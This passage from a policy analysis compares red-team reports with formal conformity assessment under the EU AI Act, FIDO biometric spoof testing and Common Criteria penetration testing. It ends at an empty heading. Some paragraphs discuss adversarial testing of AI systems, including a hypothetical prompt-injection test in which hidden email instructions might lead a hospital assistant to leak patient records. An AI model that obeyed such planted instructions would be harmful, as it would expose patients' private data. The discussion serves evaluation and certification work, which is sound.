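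A red-team report the provider commissioned before applying is not subcontracted work, because the notified body did not order it or take responsibility for it. The firm that wrote it would also be an awkward subcontractor for the same product, since it would be checking a system it had already examined for the provider.

### A face-identification system with an excellent red-team report

Suppose a company sells a system that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned supporters, in a country whose law permits this. It hired an outside firm to attack the system. Over six weeks, the firm tested the version on sale, used success criteria it had set in advance, logged every attempt and checked its automated judge against human verdicts. Its testers tried to make the system mistake one person for another, to avoid recognition and to extract faces from the database.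 Very few attempts succeeded, and the company had no say over what the firm reported.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) takes providers through the requirements one by one. The analysis below checks the red-team report against each requirement, as worded in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act.

| Article | What the Act requires | What the report supports |
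|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | The maker identifies, evaluates and reduces risks throughout the system's life | In part: the report reveals some risks, but the maker must judge whether the remaining ones are acceptable |
| 10: data | Training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and the maker checks them for bias | Untouched |
| 11: technical documentation | A file demonstrates that the system meets every requirement | In part: the report is one document in the file |
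| 12: logs | The system records each period of use, the database it consulted, the images that led to a match and the people who verified it | Untouched |
| 13: instructions | Users learn the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | In part: the report supplies figures on security |
| 14: human oversight | At least two competent people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it | Untouched |
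| 15: accuracy | The system is accurate enough for its purpose | Untouched |
| 15: robustness | The system copes with errors and faults, including those that arise in its surroundings | In part: attacks expose some faults, but not the effects of rain or a broken camera |
| 15: cybersecurity | The system resists attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance | Supported for the attacks that the firm tried |
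| 17: quality management | The maker has working procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and accountability | Untouched: one good test does not show how the company runs |

The report gives strong support to only one part of one article, Article 15, and even there it has gaps. Where appropriate, Article 15 also requires measures against tampering with the training data or with components trained by others, but the firm attacked only the finished system. A general red team also would not normally replace the specialised laboratory tests of whether photographs and masks fool face recognition.

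The gap on accuracy is probably the most serious for stadium visitors. If the system wrongly matches one visitor in a thousand, a crowd of 50,000 will produce about 50 false matches, even without an attacker. Those errors may fall mostly on groups that were rare in the training data. A red team looking for ways to deceive the system could miss these errors, while an assessor examining the data and the ordinary test results should find them.

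Article 14 is meant to limit the damage from such errors by requiring two people to confirm each identification. National or EU lawmakers may lift this rule for police, border control and some other public uses if they consider it disproportionate. For the stadium, though, the assessor has to know whether staff have the training and authority to reject a match, and whether the screen makes that easy.

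Article 9 requires testing "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't set the thresholds. If the maker had decided beforehand that impersonation should succeed in at most 1% of attempts, and none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, Kaur's bound for clean results would just about support a claim that the system meets that limit. With the same figures, the test would not meet Article 9 if the maker chose the limit after reading the report.

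The firm could have tested more widely by checking whether the logs recorded its attacks, showing stadium staff false matches to see whether they noticed, and comparing error rates for different groups of visitors. These tests would turn several of the untouched entries into partial ones. To cover the rest, the firm would have to examine how the company collected its data, handles incidents and controls changes to its products. It would then be doing much of a notified body's audit, but it still couldn't issue the certificate.

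The report is useful to the maker because it might save the notified body a security test. The body could accept the findings on the attacks the firm covered, ask for further tests on the training data, and spend its time on accuracy and oversight. This could make the assessment cheaper and perhaps better.

Red-team evidence can matter more under the Act's prohibitions. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendment bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. For a system not intended for such use, the ban depends partly on whether the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whether the provider has adequate safeguards. Testers who reproduce such output have evidence on the first point, but a regulator would still have to examine the safeguards. The amendment's recitals mention red teaming, where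 national law allows it, as a legitimate way to check compliance with the ban on child sexual abuse material.

### Certificates that count towards Article 15

The Act lets some outside evidence replace part of the assessment. Under Article 42(2), a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme creates a presumption that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The scheme's reference must have appeared in the Official Journal, and the presumption applies only to the extent that the certificate covers those requirements. If the stadium system's certificate covered only ordinary software security, for example, the presumption would not extend to manipulated images. The assessor would also still have to check accuracy, data and human oversight.

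Penetration testers may do much of the work for a security certificate, but a certification body reviews their findings against fixed requirements before deciding whether to issue the certificate. The maker's red-team report doesn't lead to such a decision, so it creates no presumption of conformity, even if its attacks were harder than the penetration testers' attacks.

Article 42(2) also accepts a statement of conformity under a recognised scheme, and EU cybersecurity law lets manufacturers issue such statements themselves for lower-risk products if the scheme permits it. A manufacturer's own statement can therefore have a legal effect that an independent red-team report lacks. One justification is that the statement refers to published requirements and a regulator can hold the manufacturer to it.

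The 2026 amendment added a second route to Article 42 for systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. Such a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in that law. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and legislators repeated it to make the connection easier to see. According to the amendment's recitals, the rule applies only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

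### What is in place so far

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. The postponement covers Article 16, which requires providers to have their systems undergo the assessment, but not Article 43.

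The amendment replaced the paragraph of Article 43 on regulated products. The old version applied Annex VII's provisions on data access, further tests and access to the model. The new version adds the assessment of the quality management system and the surveillance that follows, so a red-team report covers a smaller share of the assessment for these products than before. The amendment did not change the biometric route, Annex VI, Annex VII, or the rules on independence and subcontracting in Articles 31 and 33.

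Machinery no longer follows this route. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until that law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards recognised under the AI Act.

Only one standard in the series, EN 18286 on quality management systems, had appeared by the end of July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first to support the Act. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the October 2025 draft turns Article 17 into controls that an organisation can implement and audit. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, EN 18286 became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when a Commission decision in the Official Journal took effect.

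The new quality management standard should make it easier to show compliance with Article 17, which the red-team report did not address. It probably doesn't let the stadium company avoid a notified body. The option to choose internal control depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, including cybersecurity, and the quality management standard does not cover all of those. At the end of July 2026, the cybersecurity standard had not been published. If neither the missing standards nor common specifications are available by December 2027, the company will have to use Annex VII.

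Test evidence matters more until there is a cybersecurity standard. The company has to document how else it ensures compliance, and a good red-team report would be an obvious thing to include. But the notified body would also have less guidance on how much testing is enough, so the company would be less able to predict whether the body will accept the report.

According to VDE, a German electrotechnical association, the draft standard prEN 18285 on conformity assessment would set out the phases of an assessment, the roles of the provider and the assessor, and the types of evidence for each of the Act's requirements. If the final version specified when a notified body may rely on earlier adversarial tests, providers would know what to ask of a red team before paying for one. Without such a rule, each notified body has to set its own policy.

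The supply of notified bodies is also uncertain. The Commission must keep a public list of these bodies and the activities each may perform, which is more reliable than unofficial counts. Legislators attributed the delay partly to the late establishment of national assessment frameworks, which suggests that capacity was short in mid-2026. The codes that define each body's scope date only from July 2026.

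To ease the shortage, the amendment temporarily lets bodies already designated under the product laws in Section A assess AI in those products. Authorities must have checked the bodies' independence and competence against the main rules of Article 31, and the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A single application can cover both laws if the product law allows it. This does not directly help the stadium company, because its system is not part of such a product. The company needs a body with the biometric code, unless a public regulator is to act as the body.

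Some biometric companies will have to apply to the Commission instead. The amendment made the Commission's AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms. The Commission must entrust the tests or assessments to notified bodies acting on its behalf, so qualified bodies are still needed. General-purpose models themselves fall under separate rules that involve no conformity assessment.

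Systems already on the market have longer to comply. If the stadium company sells the first unit of its system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a privately run stadium has no such deadline. The stadium's owner might therefore have no notified-body certificate to consult for many years. Until then, the owner should ask for an independent red-team report and separate evidence of how often the system stops the wrong person.

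## Spoofing tests for face and fingerprint recognition in accredited laboratories

Notified bodies still have no standard specifying how much adversarial testing a biometric system needs. However, the biometrics industry already has a routine laboratory test, with a pass mark, for one kind of attack, the presentation attack or spoof. In this attack, someone shows a sensor a fake or altered face, finger or other body feature, such as a printed photograph held up to a phone.

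The test method comes from ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It covers impostors, who want a system to take them for somebody else, and concealers, who want it not to recognise them. Phone makers and banks worry mostly about impostors, but the stadium company has to worry about concealers because banned supporters want to avoid being recognised by its cameras. The company would therefore learn very little from a phone lock's certificate. Unlocking a phone also falls outside the biometric uses for which EU law may require a notified body, and phone makers seek certification mainly to satisfy customers.

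### Two kinds of error

A spoof detector can accept a fake as genuine or reject a genuine user as a fake. A Czech standards database, Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), reproduces the standard's error rates in English:

- The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of fakes of one type that the detector classifies as genuine.
- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks.

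These rates measure only the detector. To unlock a phone, a fake must also match the owner's stored face or finger. Tests of a complete system therefore use the *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR), the share of attacks with one type of fake that the system accepts. Testers report it with the false reject rate, the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects.

Both errors matter because a maker can easily reduce one by ignoring the other. In the standard's example, a system with a very strict setting accepts no fakes but rejects 65% of genuine attempts. With a looser setting, it accepts 41% of fakes and rejects 1% of genuine attempts. The 2023 edition also requires testers of complete systems to report the sum of the two rates, which is 65% for the strict setting and 42% for the looser one. The sum gives both errors equal weight, so a bank would still want to see the separate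 rates.

Testers also have to report the attack errors separately for each type of fake. Suppose a laboratory tests two door locks with five types, presenting each type 100 times:

| Type of fake | Lock A accepts | Lock B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 0 | 10 |
| Photograph on a screen | 0 | 10 |
| Video on a screen | 0 | 10 |
| Paper mask | 0 | 10 |
| Moulded mask | 40 | 10 |
| Average rate | 8% | 10% |
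| Worst rate | 40% | 10% |

Lock A has the better average, but a burglar who knows about the moulded mask will use only that, and will get past Lock A four times as often as past Lock B. The average also depends on how many weak fakes the laboratory includes. Adding 15 more types that never fool Lock A would lower its average from 8% to 2% without making it more secure.

The standard therefore recommends quoting the rate for the most successful type of fake within the attackers' means. But in a similar example, ISO/IEC add that if something prevents attackers from using the one successful fake, such as a guard who would notice a mask, the system with that single weakness is better. By the same reasoning, a buyer of an AI agent should ask for the attack success rate in the worst relevant scenario as well as the average.

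### From a method to a pass mark

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, and manufacturers can use it to test their own products. When a company advertises a test "to ISO 30107-3", its customers therefore learn how the testers worked but not how well the product performed.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logging in without passwords, supplies the missing rules. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers two certification programmes, one for biometric components in devices such as phones and one for software that compares a selfie with an identity document.

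| | ISO/IEC 30107-3 | FIDO's certification |
|---|---|---|
| Types of fake | The tester chooses a relevant range and describes it | Six simple types and eight harder ones |
| Attempts | The tester reports the number | 150 per type |
| Error rates | Defined, with separate results for each type | IAPAR for each type, plus the false reject rate |
| Pass mark | None | 15% or 7% per type |
| Tester | A maker or a laboratory | A laboratory that FIDO has accredited |
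| Outcome | A test report | A certificate, if the product passes |

FIDO sorts fakes into three levels according to the time, skill and equipment they take and how hard it is to copy the victim's features. A layperson can prepare a Level A attack in less than a day with ordinary equipment, for example by showing the sensor a photograph from social media. Level B allows up to a week and some proficiency, and includes paper masks and videos of the victim. Some fingerprint copies also count as Level B if the attacker's 3D printer costs less than about $500. Level C attacks take expertise and expensive equipment, and include silicone masks. Laboratories test six types of attack from Level A and eight from Level B, but none from Level C.

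For each type of fake, the laboratory makes one of each of 15 volunteers and presents it ten times, for a total of 210 fakes and 2,100 attempts across all types. The laboratory first checks that the fakes are good enough, for instance by trying them on a similar system without spoof detection. Without this check, a product could pass only because the fakes were poor. The equivalent check for a red team is to try it on a system already known to be unsafe.

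The maker fixes the product's sensitivity before the test, and the laboratory uses the same setting for fakes and for genuine users. The false reject rate must stay below 5% or 7%, depending on the certificate, with an allowance for sampling error. A phone component earns the lower level of spoof resistance if no type of fake succeeds more than 22 times in 150, and the higher level if none succeeds more than 10 times. Selfie software must meet the stricter limit for each type of fake and accept no more than 84 of the 2,100 fakes overall.

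Under these limits, a phone could pass at the higher level even if one volunteer's fake fooled it on all ten tries. If the other 14 volunteers' fakes never worked, the total would be only ten successes in 150, yet that one volunteer would have no protection against the fake. Security evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying computer products, are stricter. According to the ISO/IEC standard, evaluators may build a "golden fake" that works repeatedly, and one such attack within the agreed level of effort is enough to fail the product.

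The limits offer even less protection when an impostor can try repeatedly. If a fake has a 7% chance of working on each independent try and the phone allows five tries before asking for a PIN, the impostor gets in about 30% of the time. At 15% per try, that rises to about 56%. The FIDO Alliance expects makers to aim well below the limits, since a product close to them could fail the test by chance, but the certificate guarantees only that the product met them.

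### Who tests and who certifies

iBeta was the first laboratory that FIDO accredited for this work. It also holds accreditation under the laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, from a programme run by NIST. iBeta attacks the product and reports the results, and FIDO decides whether to issue a certificate. The adversarial test thus supplies evidence to a certification procedure and does not replace it.

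FIDO's biometric secretariat approves the fakes each laboratory chooses and checks that they are roughly equivalent across laboratories. The laboratory logs every attempt, recording the tester, the expected outcome and the actual outcome. FIDO can ask to see the log, but the maker does not receive it. Few red-team exercises give an outside reviewer this much control over the method or this much access to the raw results.

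Suppliers helped to write the 2025 requirements, although no maker can choose the pass mark for its own product. One of the editors comes from iProov, a face-verification company. iProov was also the first company to hold a certificate when FIDO launched the selfie programme, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*. This doesn't show that the rules favour iProov, and much of the expertise is in such companies, but a buyer should know that suppliers were involved.

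### What standardisation gained

Before the scheme began, makers had to prove their products' performance to each customer separately (FIDO Alliance, 2019). Now they can have a product tested once and show the result to every customer. Customers know that all products with the same certificate faced the same number of attempts and the same limits.

Comparisons between products are still imperfect because laboratories must tailor four of the eight Level B types of fake to the product's technology. This makes the test more demanding, but it also means that two phones are tested with partly different fakes. The detailed report could help a buyer see the differences, but the laboratory may not give it to outsiders, so the buyer has to ask the maker for it.

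Laboratories also offer their own tests. BioID's *Liveness Detection Certification, FIDO Certification and PAD Evaluations* (2020) describes a test of the company's software by TÜViT, a FIDO-accredited laboratory, using criteria that TÜViT considered stricter than FIDO's. This supplier's account of one test shows that laboratories' criteria can differ, but not that two laboratories disagreed about a product. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that iBeta added a "Level 3" for sophisticated face spoofs in 2025. That level is defined by iBeta, not by the ISO/IEC standard, so a buyer who sees "Level 2" or "Level 3" in an advertisement has to check which organization defined it.

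### A certified phone that any finger could unlock

In February 2019, FIDO announced that the fingerprint system in Samsung's Galaxy S10 phones was the first product to be certified. That October, Segarra (2019) reported in *Samsung Galaxy S10s With Screen Protectors Can Be Unlocked by Anyone* that any finger could unlock a phone with a screen protector over its display. Samsung acknowledged the flaw and promised a software update.

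Graham Cluley's *About that “Any fingerprint can unlock your Samsung Galaxy S10” report* suggests that the phone had failed to register the owner's finger properly through certain screen protectors and had stored something that any finger would match. This was probably not a spoof in the usual sense, because nobody needed to make a fake fingerprint. The laboratory's results may therefore have been correct for the phone it tested, but a cheap accessory had changed the phone. FIDO's current rules require laboratories to consider any protective cover that the maker allows, but laboratories can't consider every cover that an owner might buy online.

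### Attacks outside the list

Even physical fakes are too varied to catalogue completely. ISO/IEC estimate that testers could easily define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint from existing materials. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the error rates still would not apply to new materials. A good result on 14 types is therefore evidence about those types and weaker evidence about similar ones.

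FIDO's laboratories also give the maker their recipes for the fakes well before the test, so the maker can prepare for them. This benefits customers if criminals use the same fakes, but the result shows less about how the product copes with fakes the maker didn't expect. The ISO/IEC standard describes a more exploratory approach, closer to red teaming, in which testers try to improve any fake that succeeds once. FIDO's tailored fakes leave some room for this, but its pass marks depend on fixed numbers of attempts.

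The most serious gap is the injection attack, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds images or video directly into the software. FIDO added cheap deepfake videos to its list of fakes in 2023, but only when they are played on a screen in front of the camera. The spoof test does not cover the same videos when they are injected. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the laboratory CLR Labs explains that good detection of screens gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

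Under FIDO's 2025 requirements, makers of selfie software had to document their defences against injection, and the laboratory only checked the documents. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, another testing laboratory, argues in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* that injection tests must go beyond a "desk-based review" and that laboratories must repeat them regularly. Ingenium stands to gain from such tests, but the argument is sound because attackers can copy injection software and run it many times, whereas somebody has to hold a mask in front of a camera for every attempt.

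New standards are extending the tests to injection. The first, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), is a provisional specification from the European standards body CEN, initially valid for three years. It leaves spoofs to the ISO/IEC standard, so a product needs both tests. According to iProov (2026), it also allows a product to reject no more than 15% of genuine users. NIST's revised digital-identity guidelines now require defences against injection, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* describes how one certification scheme has adopted that requirement. FIDO had added injection requirements to its component programme by February 2026.

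ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard for testing injection attack detection, was still a working draft in mid-2026. Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date. Germany's cybersecurity agency was already studying injection attacks in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, so the international test method will arrive about six years later if the plan holds.

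### What general-purpose AI lacks

Spoof testers have a single, unusually clear goal, which is to get the system to accept the wrong person. The system's decision shows whether they succeeded. Testers of a language model have to decide whether an answer is harmful, and their judges often disagree. They also have to choose which of thousands of possible harms to test for.

Physical attacks are also easier to grade by effort than attacks on language models. A mask takes time, materials and a good image of the victim, and its maker has to repeat much of the work for the next victim. FIDO expects an attack's level to change as knowledge of it spreads. With a language model, that change can happen within hours, because a successful prompt takes almost no effort to copy. A limit on preparation time would therefore describe only the first attacker's work.

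Attackers also often have more attempts and more routes against AI systems than against biometric ones. FIDO limits selfie software to five verification attempts, while chatbot users can often keep trying. A face-recognition system can be attacked through its camera or the data path behind it, and extending testing from the camera to the data path took years. An AI agent may read emails, web pages and files in dozens of languages, and any of them can carry an attack.

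Narrow functions of an AI system are more promising candidates for this kind of test. For the hospital's email assistant, a laboratory could test whether hidden instructions make it send patient records to an outsider. A program can check whether a record left the hospital. The laboratory could group the attacks by type, report the success rate of the most effective type, and measure how often the assistant refuses legitimate requests at the same settings. The hospital or a certifier could then set a pass mark. The laboratory would have to renew its attacks far more often than it renews a collection of masks, and the result would cover only leaks of records, not whether the assistant misreads a doctor's message.

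## Penetration testing inside Common Criteria security certification

Common Criteria certification is broader than FIDO's spoof test, which covers one kind of attack on one function. It applies to IT products such as smartcards and operating systems, and covers any attack on the security functions that a maker claims for its product. A laboratory runs penetration tests and also examines the product's design, manuals and development process. A separate body decides whether to issue a certificate. This arrangement goes back to the 1970s, when the US military learned that a penetration test could establish little by itself.

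### The attack teams of the 1970s

In the late 1960s, many people began to use the same computer at once, and the US military wanted to keep secret files on machines that users without clearance could also reach. It had "tiger teams" attack the systems it was considering. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), an Air Force panel reported in 1972 that the teams had always got in. The panel thought patching the holes would be difficult, expensive and probably futile.

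*Computer Security* (Schell, 1979) describes several attacks in which Schell took part as an Air Force officer. Each time, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On one IBM machine that held confidential procurement data, the testers asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. They also broke into Multics, which had the best security design of the systems Schell encountered. In the master copy kept by Honeywell, the manufacturer, they planted a hidden entrance of fewer than ten instructions among 100,000. Honeywell could not find it, even knowing that it existed and how it worked, and sent it to every customer. Honeywell later corrected all the flaws the team had reported, but the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

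Schell concluded that finding and patching holes was a poor way to make a system secure. New attackers tended to find more holes after earlier teams had found all they could, and an attacker needed only one hole that the defender had missed. He thought the greater danger would come when computers had improved enough for people to take a failed attack as evidence of security. His alternative was the security kernel, a small program that controls all access to information and that experts can check against a mathematical model. Schell had a stake in this argument, because he had proposed the kernel and the Air Force had recently stopped funding it. But his account of the failed patches does not depend on the kernel's merits.

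Governments turned to evaluating systems against written criteria. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) argues that calling a system secure presupposes criteria to measure it against. Murdoch's *How Certification Systems Fail* traces the first such criteria to certification procedures that a Defense Department task force proposed in 1970. The department published the criteria in 1983 as the Orange Book, which sorted operating systems into classes from D (minimal protection) to A1 (formally verified design).

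The Orange Book solved some problems but created others. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes long disputes between vendors and evaluators over its wording. One participant in their online forum took "security relevant" to mean "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Few vendors attempted the higher classes because few customers wanted such products, and by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed evaluation in the top three classes. Other countries had meanwhile written their own criteria, so vendors had to have their products evaluated twice. In the late 1990s, Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart.

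### The parts of an evaluation

The maker begins with a security target, a document that states which security requirements the product meets and in what environment. The maker can choose these requirements itself or follow a protection profile, which sets common requirements for a category of products, such as passports or payment terminals, and so makes them easier to compare. A maker that chooses its own requirements can leave out the function that matters most to a particular buyer, so the buyer has to read the target as well as the certificate.

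The laboratory checks the target and then reviews the product's design and its instructions for users. It also examines how the maker controls changes, delivers the product and protects its premises. Common Criteria's official method, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), gives an example in which evaluators consider whether the site's fence is strong and high enough. The laboratory also runs its own functional tests to see whether the security features work as the maker describes.

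In vulnerability analysis, the evaluators list possible weaknesses, including any they noticed while reading the design, and attack the product to find out which ones an attacker could exploit in the intended environment. During these attacks, the evaluators may identify further possible weaknesses to test. A commissioned red team often works only through a product's normal interface, whereas evaluators at the higher assurance levels have the design documents and, where necessary, the source code.

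The laboratory reports its findings, verdicts and reasons to a certification body. Before issuing a certificate, that body checks whether the report is consistent with the evidence and whether the laboratory applied the method correctly. Customers abroad can often rely on the certificate as well. *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes an international arrangement under which countries harmonise their evaluations and recognise one another's certificates.

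The depth of the vulnerability analysis depends on the level the maker has chosen, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest level, the evaluators mainly search public sources for known weaknesses. At the highest, they have to set out an ordered method for going through the design evidence and then follow it. The level also fixes how capable an attacker the product must resist, measured by attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs:

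| Level | Attackers the product must resist | Scores at which a working attack fails the product |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 0 to 9 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 0 to 13 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 0 to 19 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 0 to 24 |

One working attack is enough to fail a product if it takes no more effort than the product's claimed level covers, even if people would rarely think of it. A product can still pass with known weaknesses if exploiting them takes more effort than that. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators need not test attacks beyond the claimed level.

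### Scoring an attack on a PIN

Evaluators score five factors and add up the points. The official method illustrates this with a system whose users log in at unguarded terminals with a PIN of four to six digits. All the digits must differ, and the system rejects runs such as 7654. A user who picks only four digits has 5,026 possible PINs (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040, minus 14 runs).

A terminal locks for an hour after six wrong PIN guesses, but it resets its count after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock. Finding the PIN takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours.

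The last column of the table varies the official example by requiring six-digit PINs. That leaves 151,190 possibilities, and the search takes about 52 days on average.

| Factor | Range of points | Four-digit PIN | Six-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 1 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 0 | 0 |
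| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (at least a month of access, or at least 100 copies) | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built kinds) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 17 |

The product fails at every level with four digits, but with six it could pass at AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3, though not at AVA_VAN.4. The improvement looks so large partly because a longer attack gets points for both time and access. According to the official method, the factors are not independent.

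The official example instead scores access as "easy", worth one point, and gives a total of 1, although its own table would make it 2. The method defines easy access as lasting less than a day, so 42 hours should count as moderate access, worth four points. All three totals are far below 10, so the verdict is the same, but near a threshold a disagreement like this would determine whether the product passes.

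Common Criteria states that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Evaluators may also choose values between those in the table. The score is better understood as an agreed convention than as a measurement.

### Whether laboratories reach the same score

A convention can still make findings comparable. Suppose two laboratories attack the same kind of payment terminal, and one needs an expert for a week while the other needs a layman with custom-built equipment. Under a common scale, each laboratory has to score the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment its attack took, instead of reporting only that it worked, and a reviewer can question any of the five scores.

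Scores are comparable, however, only if they use the same scale. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) gives smartcard evaluators a separate table with higher thresholds. If the easiest attack scores 20 points on the general table, the product resists attackers of Moderate potential, but the same score on the smartcard table means it resists only attackers of Basic potential. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has another version for that product group.

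Several kinds of supervision keep the scores consistent:

- Accreditation bodies check that laboratories and certification bodies are competent.
- The countries behind the scheme publish corrections and shared readings of the rules, such as Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025).
- In smartcard evaluations, the laboratory has to justify each score in its report, and the maker may challenge it. If they cannot agree with the certification body, that body decides.
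- The EU scheme, as set out in the European Commission's regulation, also has certification bodies assess one another.

Smartcard evaluators also share a catalogue of attacks they must consider for every product, although they need not carry out all of them. ENISA gives rough working times, such as about three person-months for attack tests on a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, in addition to the analysis that precedes them. This reduces the risk that a laboratory passes a product because it stopped testing early.

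These measures make it likely that two laboratories will score an attack similarly if both find it. They give much less assurance that both will find it, which a proficiency test would check.

### The EU's version

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for EUCC, the EU's own certification scheme based on Common Criteria. A "substantial" certificate covers AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and a "high" certificate covers AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Makers cannot assess their own products at either level. AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 are normally open only to products, such as smartcards, for which the EU has approved a specialised method.

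The regulation also lets a maker submit evaluation results from an earlier certification under EUCC, another EU cybersecurity scheme or one of the national schemes that EUCC replaces. The laboratory may reuse these results if they are relevant and authentic and meet the applicable requirements. The regulation does not list privately commissioned penetration tests among the results that can be reused. Such tests could still help the laboratory decide where to look for vulnerabilities, but the regulation gives no reason to expect that the laboratory could then skip its own attack tests.

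According to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, the scheme went live on 27 February 2025, and France's cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates six weeks later. One was for a Thales smartcard for tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours. By March 2026, the older national schemes in the EU could no longer issue new certificates, according to *One Year of EUCC* by atsec, a private certification body authorised up to AVA_VAN.4.

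atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* shows how specific a certificate is. It applies to version 8.7.1 of Blancco File Eraser, a program for deleting files, at the level "substantial" with AVA_VAN.2. ENISA publishes certificates together with the certification reports and security targets, so a buyer can find out what the maker claimed. For an AI system, such a certificate could also count under Article 42(2) of the AI Act.

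The legal basis for EUCC may change soon. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made in January 2026, would replace the law on which the scheme rests.

### Paperwork, patches and broken products

Makers have complained about the cost of evaluation since the Orange Book. Lipner reports that evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower evaluation classes, and makers hired staff or contractors to write them. The documents satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the people who built the products. Early Common Criteria evaluations were similar.

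One response is to limit the time spent on evaluation. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640, that includes estimates of the work for each task so that a scheme can plan an evaluation of fixed length. The standard keeps penetration testing and the calculation of attack potential. The maker knows in advance how long the evaluation will take, but evaluators with a deadline may leave difficult attacks untried.

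Slow certification can also leave the evidence out of date, because researchers may publish a new weakness while the certification body is still reviewing the report. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security therefore asks for a new search of public databases if 30 days have passed since the last one.

The harder problem is that a certificate covers only one version. Under EUCC, products sold as certified must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme, lists repairing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires a new evaluation. A customer may then have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a repaired version without a certificate. Schell's experience with Honeywell shows why the rule exists,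 since that repair created the next vulnerability, but the customer is still probably safer with the patch.

The amendment reduces the burden somewhat. Changes that do not harm the product's assurance need only a maintenance procedure, and one certification can cover a series of related products. If the product stays the same but attackers improve, the certification body can have the product reassessed. Under the scheme's Annex IV, which Lexaris reproduces, the same laboratory does the reassessment, reuses earlier results that still apply and concentrates on the vulnerability analysis. If the product no longer resists attack well enough, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

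The most damaging criticism of certification is that it may not make products harder to break. Independent researchers began publishing weaknesses in commercial products in the late 1990s, and Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He adds that the member countries eventually saw no benefit in the earlier, detailed product examinations.

Defenders of certification can answer that a certificate covers only resistance to attackers of a stated level in a stated environment. This is correct, but it does little to help a buyer who has read only the word "certified". A better answer is that testing varies enormously in depth. Lipner's history mostly concerns general commercial software, and an evaluation that relies on public lists of weaknesses can't be expected to find new ones. Smartcards at AVA_VAN.5 undergo months of specialised attacks, so his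 finding is weaker evidence about them. Settling the matter would require comparing how often certified and uncertified smartcards fail in use.

### Attack potential and AI systems

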